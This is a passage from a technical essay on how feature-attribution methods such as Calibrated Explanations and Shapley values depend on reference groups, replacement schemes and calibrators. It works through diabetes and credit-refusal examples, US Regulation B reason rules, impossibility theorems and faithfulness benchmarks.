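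Calibrated Explanations could give either of the first two answers. The contribution is −0.05 if the user treats the number of missed payments as categorical and +0.20 if the user treats it as numerical.

Counting every value equally is the least defensible choice for a feature like this one, because very rare values can dominate the average. If a few applicants had five or six missed payments, with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.75 respectively, the contribution in the first row would change from −0.05 to about −0.18.

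The other references suit different readers. Someone who wants to know what separated them from approval should be compared with people who just passed. A bank that wants to know what is unusual about a customer would probably use all applicants, but common characteristics then get very small contributions. Suppose 90% of applicants rent, and renting instead of owning raises the default probability by 0.20. Renting then contributes only +0.02 for a renter, while owning contributes −0.18 for an owner.

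### When an average hides opposite effects

The diabetes patient's group average for glucose, 0.49, comes only from lower readings. In the alternative explanation for the same patient, Löfström and colleagues show that higher glucose would make diabetes more likely. Suppose the higher readings gave an average probability of 0.71. The average over both sides would then be 0.60, the same as the patient's own probability. Glucose, the most influential feature, would have a contribution of zero and drop off the list, because a lower reading reduces the risk by as much as a higher one raises it.

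Löfström and colleagues avoid this kind of average by using a single cut-off. Cancellation mainly affects people in the middle of a steady rising or falling trend. For example, a shorter time in the job might raise the default risk and a longer time reduce it, so the two effects offset each other in the average. If the risk is lowest at the person's own length of employment, shorter and longer times both raise it, and the average at least has the right sign.

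A single cut-off avoids the cancellation but treats similar people very differently. Suppose two patients have glucose readings of 106 and 107, the cut-off is 106.5, and both have a probability of 0.52. The method compares the first patient with people above the cut-off. If their average probability is 0.65, the contribution is −0.13. The second patient is compared with people below the cut-off, and if their average is 0.49, the contribution is +0.03.

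An average over one side can also hide opposite effects if the risk falls and then rises again within that side. Printing the lowest and highest probabilities next to the average would reveal this, and the method has already computed both.

### Replacing a feature regardless of the others

The diabetes patient is young and has had at most six pregnancies. To compute the pregnancy contribution of −0.07, the method makes copies of her record that keep her age but change the number of pregnancies to seven or more. If she is 23, the data may include nobody her age with that many pregnancies.

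This is marginal replacement, which takes values from the reference group whatever the person's other features are. The alternative is conditional replacement, which uses only values that occur alongside those other features. For a set S of known features, Sarpong and Commey define the two versions of v(S) like this:

marginal v(S) = average of f(x_S, X′), where X′ holds the replacement values for the other features

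conditional v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

A contribution can be measured against the model's average output over copies of the person or over real people who share the person's known features. In general, the two averages agree only if the features are independent.

An extreme example shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of all patients are 25 years old with two pregnancies, the other half are 45 with eight, and there are no other combinations. The model gives 0.30 to 25-year-olds and 0.50 to 45-year-olds, and it ignores pregnancies completely. For a 25-year-old with two pregnancies, the values of v are:

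| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Age | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Pregnancies | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.30 |

They differ only when pregnancies are known and age is not. Marginal replacement then gives half the copies an age of 45 with two pregnancies, a combination that never occurs. Conditional replacement keeps the age at 25, because everyone with two pregnancies is 25. The contributions follow from these values:

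| | Marginal: age | Marginal: pregnancies | Conditional: age | Conditional: pregnancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-one contribution | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Shapley value | −0.10 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Leave-one-out contribution | −0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With conditional replacement, the Shapley values give half the credit to pregnancies, which the model never uses. Leave-one-out contributions always give zero to a feature the model ignores, because replacing it can't change the output. But age gets zero as well, because the number of pregnancies reveals it. If Calibrated Explanations switched to conditional replacement, strongly correlated features could all drop off the list, including the ones the model relies on. In the OR lending model, the reasons were hidden because the features interacted, but here correlation alone is enough to hide them.

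Marginal replacement has a different weakness. Consider a second model that gives the same probabilities to all real patients but behaves differently on combinations that nobody has:

| | 25, two pregnancies | 45, eight pregnancies | 45, two pregnancies | 25, eight pregnancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Second model | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

For the second model, the marginal leave-one-out contributions are −0.30 for age and +0.10 for pregnancies, compared with −0.10 and 0 for the first. Yet the two models would give every patient the same prediction. The whole difference comes from the two impossible combinations, and the training data contain no information about what to predict there. Calibration is also least trustworthy on copies with these combinations. Conditional replacement gives identical contributions for both models.

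Someone who wants to know how the program behaves on any possible input would still call the marginal answer correct, since the second model does use pregnancies, but someone who cares only about patients the clinic could actually see would call it misleading.

### The case for each kind of replacement

Janzing and colleagues (2020) favour marginal replacement, as do Sundararajan and Najmi. Chen and colleagues report that both groups object to conditional Shapley values because these values can credit features the model doesn't use. The usual dummy axiom doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to features that never change v(S), and pregnancies do change v(S) under conditional replacement. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore proposed a stricter version, under which a feature must get zero if changing it never changes the model's output.

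Chen and colleagues cite Frye and colleagues (2019), who object that marginal replacement evaluates the model on "impossible data points". Chen and colleagues themselves see a use for both marginal and conditional replacement.

Marginal and conditional Shapley values differ, for example, for a linear model that predicts whether people will die within five years, using health survey data on 25,535 people. The model uses age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body-mass index. Marginal values give body-mass index no credit. Conditional values give it some credit, and give the other features less, because it is correlated with them.

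If a lender leaves out a sensitive feature but the model reconstructs it from other information, an auditor could use conditional values to show that the feature still matters. Chen and colleagues note, though, that simply checking which features are correlated with the sensitive one would also work.

Their loan experiment supports marginal replacement. They trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending site LendingClub and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. They then set up to ten features to their average values, one at a time in ranked order, and measured how far the log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell much more with the marginal ranking.

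This result was guaranteed, because for a model that is linear in log-odds, the marginal Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = β_i (x_i − μ_i),

where β_i is the feature's coefficient and μ_i is its average. That is exactly how much the log-odds fall when the feature is set to its average, so no other ranking could have done better. It is a good illustration of what marginal contributions measure, but it isn't independent evidence for them. The test also assumes that an applicant can change one feature without changing the others, which is often unrealistic.

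Chen and colleagues' biological experiment supports conditional replacement. They took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Their model was a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did because they also gave credit to genes the model had left out, which is useful to a biologist choosing genes for further tests. But switching to Elastic Net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features, helped marginal values spread the credit too, so a better model can sometimes serve the same purpose as conditional replacement.

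Conditional averages are also hard to compute. In a dataset of 768 diabetes records with eight features, very few patients match on seven of them, so there is almost nobody to average over. Chen and colleagues assumed that their features followed a multivariate normal distribution, and other researchers train a separate model to fill in the missing values. The explanation then depends on that assumption or extra model as well as on the classifier.

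Marginal replacement is the better default for explaining a particular classifier, and Chen and colleagues recommend it for most uses of this kind. Checking the copies against the data would still be sensible. The software could warn the user when no real patient is close to a copy. It could also take replacement values for pregnancies only from patients within ten years of the same age, which would remove the strangest combinations without fixing the feature at its actual value.

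### Calibrating within groups

A reference group can also affect the calibrator. In their 2024 paper on fairness, *Conditional Calibrated Explanations*, Helena and Tuwe Löfström fit a separate calibrator for each category of people. They were worried about biased data, such as hiring data mostly about men. If a model's scores mean something different for women, a calibrator fitted to everyone will mostly reflect the men.

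For example, suppose a missed payment raises a loan applicant's raw score from 0.40 to 0.60, and 80% of the applicants at each score are employees, while the rest are self-employed. The calibrated probabilities might be:

| Calibrator fitted to | Score of 0.40 | Score of 0.60 | Contribution of the missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Employees | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
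| Self-employed applicants | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

With the shared calibrator, a self-employed applicant would get a probability that is too low and a contribution about half as large as it should be. A separate calibrator for the self-employed would avoid this but widen the uncertainty interval, because only about 100 people in a calibration set of 500 are self-employed.

"Conditional" means something different here than in conditional replacement. Separate calibrators change the probability assigned to a score, but they don't by themselves change which replacement values the method tries. To compare a self-employed applicant's income only with that of other self-employed people, the software would also have to take its replacement incomes from that group.

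The contribution of the feature that defines the groups depends on which calibrator the method uses after changing that feature. Suppose employment type defines the groups but the classifier ignores it. The method copies a self-employed applicant with a score of 0.60 and changes the copy's employment type to employee, which leaves the score the same. If the copy keeps the original calibrator, employment type contributes nothing. If it moves to the employees' calibrator, employment type contributes 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15. The contribution of 0.15 is correct for the whole system, because employment type affects the probability through the calibrator, while zero is correct only for the classifier.

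### How US lenders may choose their reasons

For decades, lenders in the United States have had to choose a reference group because they must give refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. Regulation B contains the detailed rules, and *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on it, describes two acceptable methods for credit-scoring systems. Both identify the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Lenders may also use any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either one.

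Suppose the pass mark is 100, and a refused applicant has 75 points:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 20 | 30 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 30 | 15 | 35 | 20 |
| Income | 40 | 45 | 5 | 55 | 15 |
| Total | 75 | 105 | 30 | 140 | 65 |

The main reason is a short credit history by the first method and missed payments by the second. A lender could properly give either. The applicant would probably be told all three factors anyway, but a larger scorecard might have twenty, and the CFPB advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The choice of average can then determine which factors the applicant hears about. The first average also depends on the pass mark, so the reasons can change when the lender raises it, even if the scorecard stays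 the same.

Recent changes to Regulation B have not changed these methods. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a rule issued on April 22, 2026 removed liability for neutral practices that have unequal effects on protected groups. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The rule took effect on July 21, according to the law firm Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*. A second rule, dated May 1, removed reasons for refusal from the data that lenders must report about small-business loans. These reports are separate from the notices lenders send to applicants.

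The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the April rule on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Their case concerns the three changes in that rule, not the choice of reasons.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars that the bureau withdrew on May 12, 2025. The 2022 circular was about giving reasons for credit decisions based on complex algorithms, and the 2023 circular was about the sample forms for those reasons. The commentary still applies to complex models, but it has no worked method for them.

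### Why the rule fits a scorecard

In an additive scorecard, missed payments earn the same points whatever the applicant's income. The average points for missed payments therefore have a clear meaning, and the shortfalls add up to the gap between the applicant's total and the average total. In the example, they sum to 30 and 65. As in any additive model, marginal leave-one-out contributions and Shapley values against the same group equal the shortfalls, apart from the sign.

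A model with interactions has no separate points for each factor, so a lender has to choose a substitute for them. In the OR model, everyone who passes has neither a missed payment nor a low income. Measured against that group, both leave-one-out shortfalls are still zero, so they leave the lender with no reason to give. The Shapley value of each factor is still 0.4.

Under the AND model, an applicant can pass with one of the two problems. Suppose 80% of those who pass have neither, 10% have only a missed payment and 10% have only a low income. For a refused applicant with both, replacing the missed payment with values from this group lowers the probability from 0.9 to an average of 0.18, so the missed payment contributes 0.72. Low income also contributes 0.72. The two contributions add up to 1.44, but the difference in probability between the applicant and those who passed is only 0.8.

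Two other parts of the commentary limit which substitute a lender can safely use. The reasons must relate only to factors that the system scored, which rules out any method that might credit an unused feature, as conditional Shapley values can. The lender also may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, as leave-one-out contributions do in the OR model. Marginal Shapley values against applicants who just passed avoid both problems and keep a reference group that the CFPB already accepts. However, computing these values can still involve evaluating the model on combinations of feature values that no applicant has, and it is hard to show that the results are "substantially similar" to those of a points method when the model has no points.

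## What has been proved and tested about faithfulness

The diabetes patient's glucose contribution of 0.11 depends on which output is being explained and which readings the patient's is compared with. Other choices could make the contribution zero or negative, so it can only be faithful for a particular output and set of comparison readings.

Sarpong and Commey make this the central argument of their survey. They write that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and propose ten things that researchers should report when they use contributions. Here is their checklist, filled in for the 0.11:

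| What to report | Glucose contribution of 0.11 |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Classifier and Venn-Abers calibrator together; calibrated probability |
| What counts as a feature | Each of eight columns in the record; glucose is numerical |
| Reference values | Three percentiles of the readings of 106.5 or less |
| Meaning of an absent feature | Replaced whatever the patient's other features are |
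| Combinations tried | One change at a time |
| Properties | Unused features get zero; no completeness |
| Sampling and uncertainty | No random sampling; bounds of 0.07 and 0.15 |
| Sanity checks | Apparently none published |
| Tests of faithfulness and stability | Stability only |
| Known ways to fail | Interactions, unrealistic copies, flat steps in the calibrator |

A typical sanity check replaces the model's learned parameters with random ones and tests whether the contributions change. Calibrated Explanations would almost certainly pass, because with random scores the calibrator would assign nearly everyone a probability equal to the overall diabetes rate, and the contributions would shrink towards zero. But Sarpong and Commey consider such checks necessary but not sufficient. The lack of a faithfulness test is a more serious gap than the lack of a sanity check.

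### Tests have questions built into them

Tests of faithfulness also depend on the question. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published tests in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the actual case, which changes in the output count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.

Two of these tests disagree about the OR lending model with a short job history. Comprehensiveness removes the stated reasons and rewards a large drop in the output. Sufficiency keeps only the stated reasons and rewards a small drop. Suppose a lender can give only one reason to the applicant with a default probability of 0.93:

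| Reason given | Drop when it is removed | Drop when only it is kept |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0 | 0.03 |
| Short job history | 0.03 | 0.80 |

The job history ranks above the missed payment on comprehensiveness but below it on sufficiency. For a single feature, the comprehensiveness score is the leave-one-out contribution, while sufficiency ranks features by their add-one contributions. Each test therefore favours one kind of contribution by definition.

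Shanklin and colleagues found a similar link in a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for explaining credit refusals. The procedure calculates Shapley values against an approved reference applicant and reports the factors with the largest values. It ranks possible notices in exactly the same order as a weighted correlation between the drop in the score and the share of the named factors that have been replaced. If the bank tested the procedure with that correlation, it would get the best possible result but learn nothing about whether Shapley values are the right basis for a notice.

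### A limit on what contributions can reveal

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that contributions from methods that are both complete and linear, such as Shapley values, can do no better than random guessing at inferring some kinds of model behaviour. The theorem applies when the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for neural networks.

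For example, suppose two models use only glucose, five readings are equally common, and the patient's reading is 150.

| Glucose | 90 | 115 | 140 | 150 (actual) | 160 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Model B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The Shapley value of glucose is 0.60 − 0.49 = 0.11 in both models, but a slightly higher glucose reading raises the risk in model A and lowers it in model B. A reader who sees only the Shapley value therefore can't tell which model produced it.

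This theorem limits what people can infer from contributions in the worst case. It doesn't imply that the contributions are wrong, or that they are uninformative about every model. The result is easy to overstate. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no method can be linear, complete and faithful in a certain sense, so disagreement between methods is unavoidable. Another 2026 paper, on feature rankings, describes it as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but Shapley values have both.

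The theorem doesn't apply directly to leave-one-out contributions because they aren't complete, but they can have the same problem. With the same five readings as replacement values, the leave-one-out contribution of glucose is also 0.11 in both models. Calibrated Explanations uses only readings on the far side of the cut-off, so its contributions also can't show what happens close to the patient's reading.

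However, a leave-one-out contribution does answer one question exactly: how the prediction compares with its average over the chosen replacement values.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first, because running the model repeatedly on relevant inputs can then work better than many complicated attribution methods. In the example, one more prediction, at a reading of 160, distinguishes the two models. The alternative explanations in Calibrated Explanations are close to this approach because they list the new probability for each change.

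### Rankings when features are correlated

A second theorem is about retraining. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by their overall importance to a model, such as the average size of their SHAP values over many cases. They would like a ranking to have three properties:

- **Faithful:** If one feature is more important than another in a model, the ranking puts it higher.
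- **Stable:** The ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- **Complete:** The ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties. (This has nothing to do with contributions adding up to the prediction.)

No feature ranking can be complete, stable and faithful to every model if training can produce two models that rank the same two features in opposite orders, an assumption called the Rashomon property. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features first, and a stable ranking has to put the same one first for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. The proof needs no other assumptions and has been checked in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

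Correlation makes the Rashomon property likely. In the earlier example, patients were either 25 with two pregnancies or 45 with eight. One model could use only age and another only pregnancies, and they would give every real patient the same prediction. A faithful explanation should rank age first for one model and pregnancies first for the other, so no single ranking is right for both.

Caraker and colleagues go further and say that ranking a correlated pair is a coin flip. This needs the stronger assumption that the two features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them would leave the distribution of the data unchanged. Correlation doesn't guarantee this. If two features are moderately correlated but only one affects the outcome, a sensible model trained on enough data will nearly always rank that one first.

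Caraker and colleagues also derive formulas for how unequal the importance of two correlated features should be. For boosted trees, the ratio is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives 5.3, but the ratios in their experiments were 2.0 for trees with a single split, 1.3 for trees of depth 3 and 1.9 for depth 6. They describe their formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions. Lean confirms that the formula follows from its assumptions, but can't check whether real boosted trees meet them.

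Unstable rankings seem common in practice. Caraker and colleagues found them in 68% of 77 public data sets. Their remedy, DASH, is to train perhaps 25 models, average each feature's importance across them, and report a tie when two features are interchangeable. This is a good way to learn which features models of a certain type tend to use, but it doesn't explain the one model that a lender used to refuse someone, because the average also includes 24 models that the lender didn't use.

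So the theorem isn't an objection to explaining a single model. But it affects how to read the Löfström group's robustness experiment, where the top contribution typically moved by about 12 percentage points after retraining. Some of that movement may be correct, because the retrained models may use the features differently, and an explanation that stayed the same would then be less faithful.

### Models with known answers

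Neither theorem measures how accurate a particular method is, so researchers also need tests. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 relevant publications, sorted the measures in them into 41 groups, and concluded that the field has no agreed standard.

The most direct test uses a model whose correct contributions are already known. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, generated 2,000 formulas, each a sum of terms that use one or more features. They treated each term's value as the correct contribution and compared it with the contributions from five explanation methods. SHAP did best, but every method got worse as the formulas included more features, more interactions, or more features per interaction.

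They also trained models with a known additive structure on real data. The table shows the average cosine distance between the true and estimated contributions for four of the methods. The distance is 0 if the two lists have the same proportions and 1 if they are unrelated. PDP (partial dependence plot) is closely related to add-one contributions.

| Data and model | SHAP | LIME | PDP | MAPLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
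| House prices, GAM | 0.001 | 0.709 | 0.340 | 0.652 |
| House prices, neural network | 0.001 | 0.182 | 0.278 | 0.431 |
| Reoffending, GAM | 0.000 | 0.781 | 0.821 | 0.863 |
| Home-equity credit, GAM | 0.003 | 0.949 | 0.795 | 0.962 |
| Handwritten digits, neural network | 0.049 | 0.253 | 0.660 | 0.318 |

SHAP's excellent scores are partly due to how the test handles interactions. When a term uses several features, Carmichael and Scheirer compare its effect with the sum of those features' contributions, regardless of how the method divides that sum among them. In the AND lending model, the true joint effect is 0.8. The Shapley values of 0.4 and 0.4 add up to 0.8, so they pass, while the leave-one-out contributions of 0.8 and 0.8 add up to 1.6. Contributions of 0.8 and 0, or 5 and −4.2, would also pass.

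Cosine distance also misses errors in the overall size of the contributions, because doubling every contribution doesn't change it. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore also measured Euclidean distance, which does reflect these errors.

By contrast, some newer benchmarks favor one-feature-at-a-time explanations. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) defines a feature's "true" importance as the change in the model's output when only that feature changes. Its tabular test uses a neural network with three features, each with 101 possible values from 0 to 1, and lowers one feature at a time by 0.01.

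A leave-one-out method that used the same small step as the benchmark would get a perfect score by definition. Calibrated Explanations is also a leave-one-out method, but it makes much larger changes, so it could score badly. If the benchmark included the OR lending model, the "true" importance of both the missed payment and the low income would be zero, so a method that showed neither reason would pass.

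*XAI-Units* (2025) provides small models for testing specific behaviours. In one of them, a yes/no feature determines the weight of a numerical feature. Suppose the weight is 5 for "yes" and 2 for "no", and the case has "yes" and a numerical value of 1, so the output is 5. Setting the number to 0 lowers the output by 5, and changing "yes" to "no" lowers it by 3. The benchmark replaces features one at a time in another of its tests. If it does the same here, the correct answers add up to 8, although the output is 5.

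*AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses separate data sets for linear, sparse and interacting effects. It takes the true contributions from the formula that generated the data, but the explanations describe a neural network trained on those data. If the network learned something different from the formula, a faithful explanation would score lower. The benchmark reduces this problem by using only cases that the network classified correctly, but a network can classify a case correctly without having learned the formula.

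A good score on a known-answer test is strong evidence that a method gives the answers the benchmark defines as correct, for models like those in the benchmark. Before relying on the score, it's worth calculating what that definition gives for a simple AND or OR model.

### Deletion tests and infidelity

Deletion tests work on any model, because they don't need a correct answer. They remove features in order of importance and record how quickly the output falls. These are the results for the OR model with a short job history:

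| Order of removal | Start | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out: job history, missed payment, income | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Shapley: missed payment, income, job history | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The average probability after a removal is 0.63 for the leave-one-out order and 0.39 for the Shapley order. A faster fall is better, so the test correctly gives a worse score to the leave-one-out list, which fails to show the two main reasons. But the test uses only the order of the features. In the AND model, doubling both contributions wouldn't change the order, so the test can't detect double counting.

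It can also give a method a good score for the wrong reason. A record with several replaced features may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the record is strange rather than because the features were important. The score also depends on the replacement values, as the contributions do.

Infidelity takes the sizes of the contributions into account. It alters some features, adds up their contributions to predict the change in the output, and takes the average squared difference from the actual change. The result depends heavily on which features the test alters together. For an applicant with both problems, the squared errors are the same under the AND and OR models:

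| Features replaced | Leave-one-out error | Shapley error |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.64 | 0 |

If the test replaces both features in a share q of its comparisons, the infidelity is 0.64q for leave-one-out contributions and 0.16(1 − q) for Shapley values. Leave-one-out contributions have lower infidelity when q is below 0.2, Shapley values do when q is above 0.2, and the two are equal at 0.2. A report that one method has lower infidelity should therefore also state how many features the test changed at a time.

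A simpler test checks whether the contributions sum to the prediction minus the baseline. Sarpong and Commey point out that methods with completeness pass this test by definition, and the test can't detect interactions.

### Remove and retrain

Sara Hooker and colleagues designed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to deal with the unfamiliar inputs that deletion tests create. As *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes it, the test takes the part of each case that an explanation method ranks as most important, replaces it with a fixed value, trains a new model on the altered data, and measures how far accuracy drops. The altered cases are familiar to the new model because it was trained on them. A large drop shows that the method found information that is useful for predicting the outcome and hard to replace.

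But as in the retraining experiment by Decker and colleagues, the original model may not have used that information. Suppose a model relies entirely on age, and the number of pregnancies carries the same information. A faithful explanation ranks age first. After the test removes age, the new model uses pregnancies and is just as accurate, so the faithful explanation gets a bad score.

The pattern of removals can also reveal the answer. Suppose an explanation ranks glucose first for diabetic patients and age first for everyone else. In the altered data, a blank glucose reading means that the patient is diabetic. The new model could learn this and make perfect predictions, even though the test removed the top-ranked feature from every record. One variant, ROAD, fills the gaps with noisy estimates from the remaining values to reduce this leakage.

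ROAR's best-known result was that many popular explanation methods did no better than choosing features at random. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) attributes this mainly to the test rather than the methods, because the test makes an unrealistic assumption that causes problems with the signs of contributions. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that the same method can do well when the test removes the most important features first and badly when it removes the least important first.

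Retraining a model that outputs a calibrated probability would produce a new classifier and probably a new calibrator. A test based on retraining could help researchers choose which measurements to collect, but it is poor evidence about the system a hospital already uses.

### Expected error of a short explanation

Another approach is to measure how often a short explanation would mislead someone. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) give the example of a loan application approved for two stated reasons, an income of at least $65,000 and debt payments of at most 30% of income. If 2% of the applicants who meet both conditions would be refused, the explanation's relevance error is 0.02. Readers can understand that number without knowing about Shapley values.

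Koriche and colleagues extend this to explanations with weights. They first turn every feature into a yes/no condition, coded as +1 or −1. An explanation w may give a nonzero weight to at most k conditions, and its contributions must add up exactly to the model's output for the actual case. There are two ways to measure its error:

- **Relevance error:** Take all the inputs for which the explanation gives the same total as for the actual case. Measure how much the model's outputs for them differ from its output for the actual case.
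- **Fidelity error:** Take inputs near the actual case, and measure how far the explanation's total is from the model's output for each one.

Both errors are averages of squared differences, divided by 4 so that the largest possible error is 1 when outputs lie between −1 and 1. Minimizing the relevance error is extremely hard for neural networks, so the method minimizes the fidelity error instead. Koriche and colleagues prove that

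relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error,

where a larger σ means that the inputs lie closer to the actual case. With two conditions and σ = 2, the multiplier is about 1.3, so a low fidelity error is a useful guarantee. With five conditions and σ = 0, where all inputs are equally likely, the multiplier is 32, and the guarantee is much weaker.

In their experiments, explanations built this way consistently had a lower relevance error than LIME's. LIME sometimes had the lower fidelity error, because its contributions don't have to match the model's output for the actual case.

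Even a relevance error of zero doesn't show that the weights describe the effect of changing a feature. Suppose the AND and OR models output +1 for a refusal and −1 for an approval, and the explanation gives each of the two problems a weight of 0.5. For an applicant with both problems, the weights total 1, which matches the output of both models. No other combination gives a total of 1, so the relevance error is zero for both models. Yet fixing one problem would lead to an approval under AND and make no difference under OR.

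Limiting the explanation to one condition does distinguish the OR model from the AND model. If all combinations are equally likely, "missed payment" alone has a relevance error of 0 under OR, because every applicant who missed a payment is refused. Under AND the error is 0.5, because half of those applicants are approved. Comparing the errors of explanations of different lengths could therefore show whether one reason is enough.

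### A test that would settle the question

Apparently no one has published a test of any of these kinds for Calibrated Explanations. Its developers tested repeatability, speed and calibration. It isn't among the five methods that Carmichael and Scheirer tested or the nine that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested.

The most useful test would measure how far the contributions are from adding up, and whether the classifier or the calibrator is responsible. It could go like this:

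1. Write formulas with known effects, and use them directly as classifiers so that training can't change them. Include purely additive formulas, AND and OR pairs of different strengths, and exclusive-or pairs.
2. Draw cases from these formulas' probabilities, with independent features in some data sets and correlated features in others. Then distort the classifiers' scores, for example by doubling the log-odds, so that there is something to correct.
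3. Calibrate the scores with Platt scaling, isotonic regression and Venn-Abers, using 100, 1,000 and 10,000 calibration cases. Keep an uncalibrated version for comparison.
4. Compute the contributions for each case. Then replace all the features together, using the same replacement values, and record the total change in the output.
5. Subtract the total change from the sum of the contributions.

In terms of the joint effects m(S), the result of the last step is

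gap = sum of (|S| − 1) × m(S) over all nonempty S.

Separate effects cancel out, an interaction between two features counts once, and one among three features counts twice. The gap is therefore zero for any additive model. The earlier example of a classifier that adds 0.3 to its raw score for each of two problems shows how the test would identify the calibrator's part:

| Output explained | Sum of contributions | Total change | Gap |
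|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Calibrated, with the jump at 0.65 | 1.6 | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| Calibrated, with the jump at 0.35 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

The classifier has no interaction, so the calibrator causes the whole gap in the last two rows. With a small calibration set, some of the gap might be due to chance, so the test should repeat step 3 with new calibration cases to measure how much the gap varies.

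Positive and negative interactions can cancel in the gap, so the test should also calculate the interaction for each pair of features. It should also directly count hidden reasons, which could reasonably be defined as pairs of features that change the probability by at least 0.10 when replaced together, although each feature contributes less than 0.02.

The computation is manageable. With eight numerical features and three replacement values for each, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 ways to replace all eight. A random sample of 1,000 would estimate the average probability with a standard error of at most 0.016.

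The researchers could judge whether a gap is large by comparing it with the uncertainty the explanation already reports. The bounds on the diabetes patient's glucose contribution, for example, are 0.08 apart. If typical gaps were around 0.01 and hidden reasons were rare, reading the contributions one at a time would be fairly safe for that kind of model and calibrator. If typical gaps were 0.10 or more, interactions would distort the explanation by more than the bounds suggest, and it would also need joint terms or Shapley values.

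The planted formulas are needed to check that the test finds the interactions it should. Calculating the gap doesn't require a known answer, so anyone with a classifier, a calibrator and some calibration data could also do it for real patients or loan applicants. The software could print the gap under each list of contributions.
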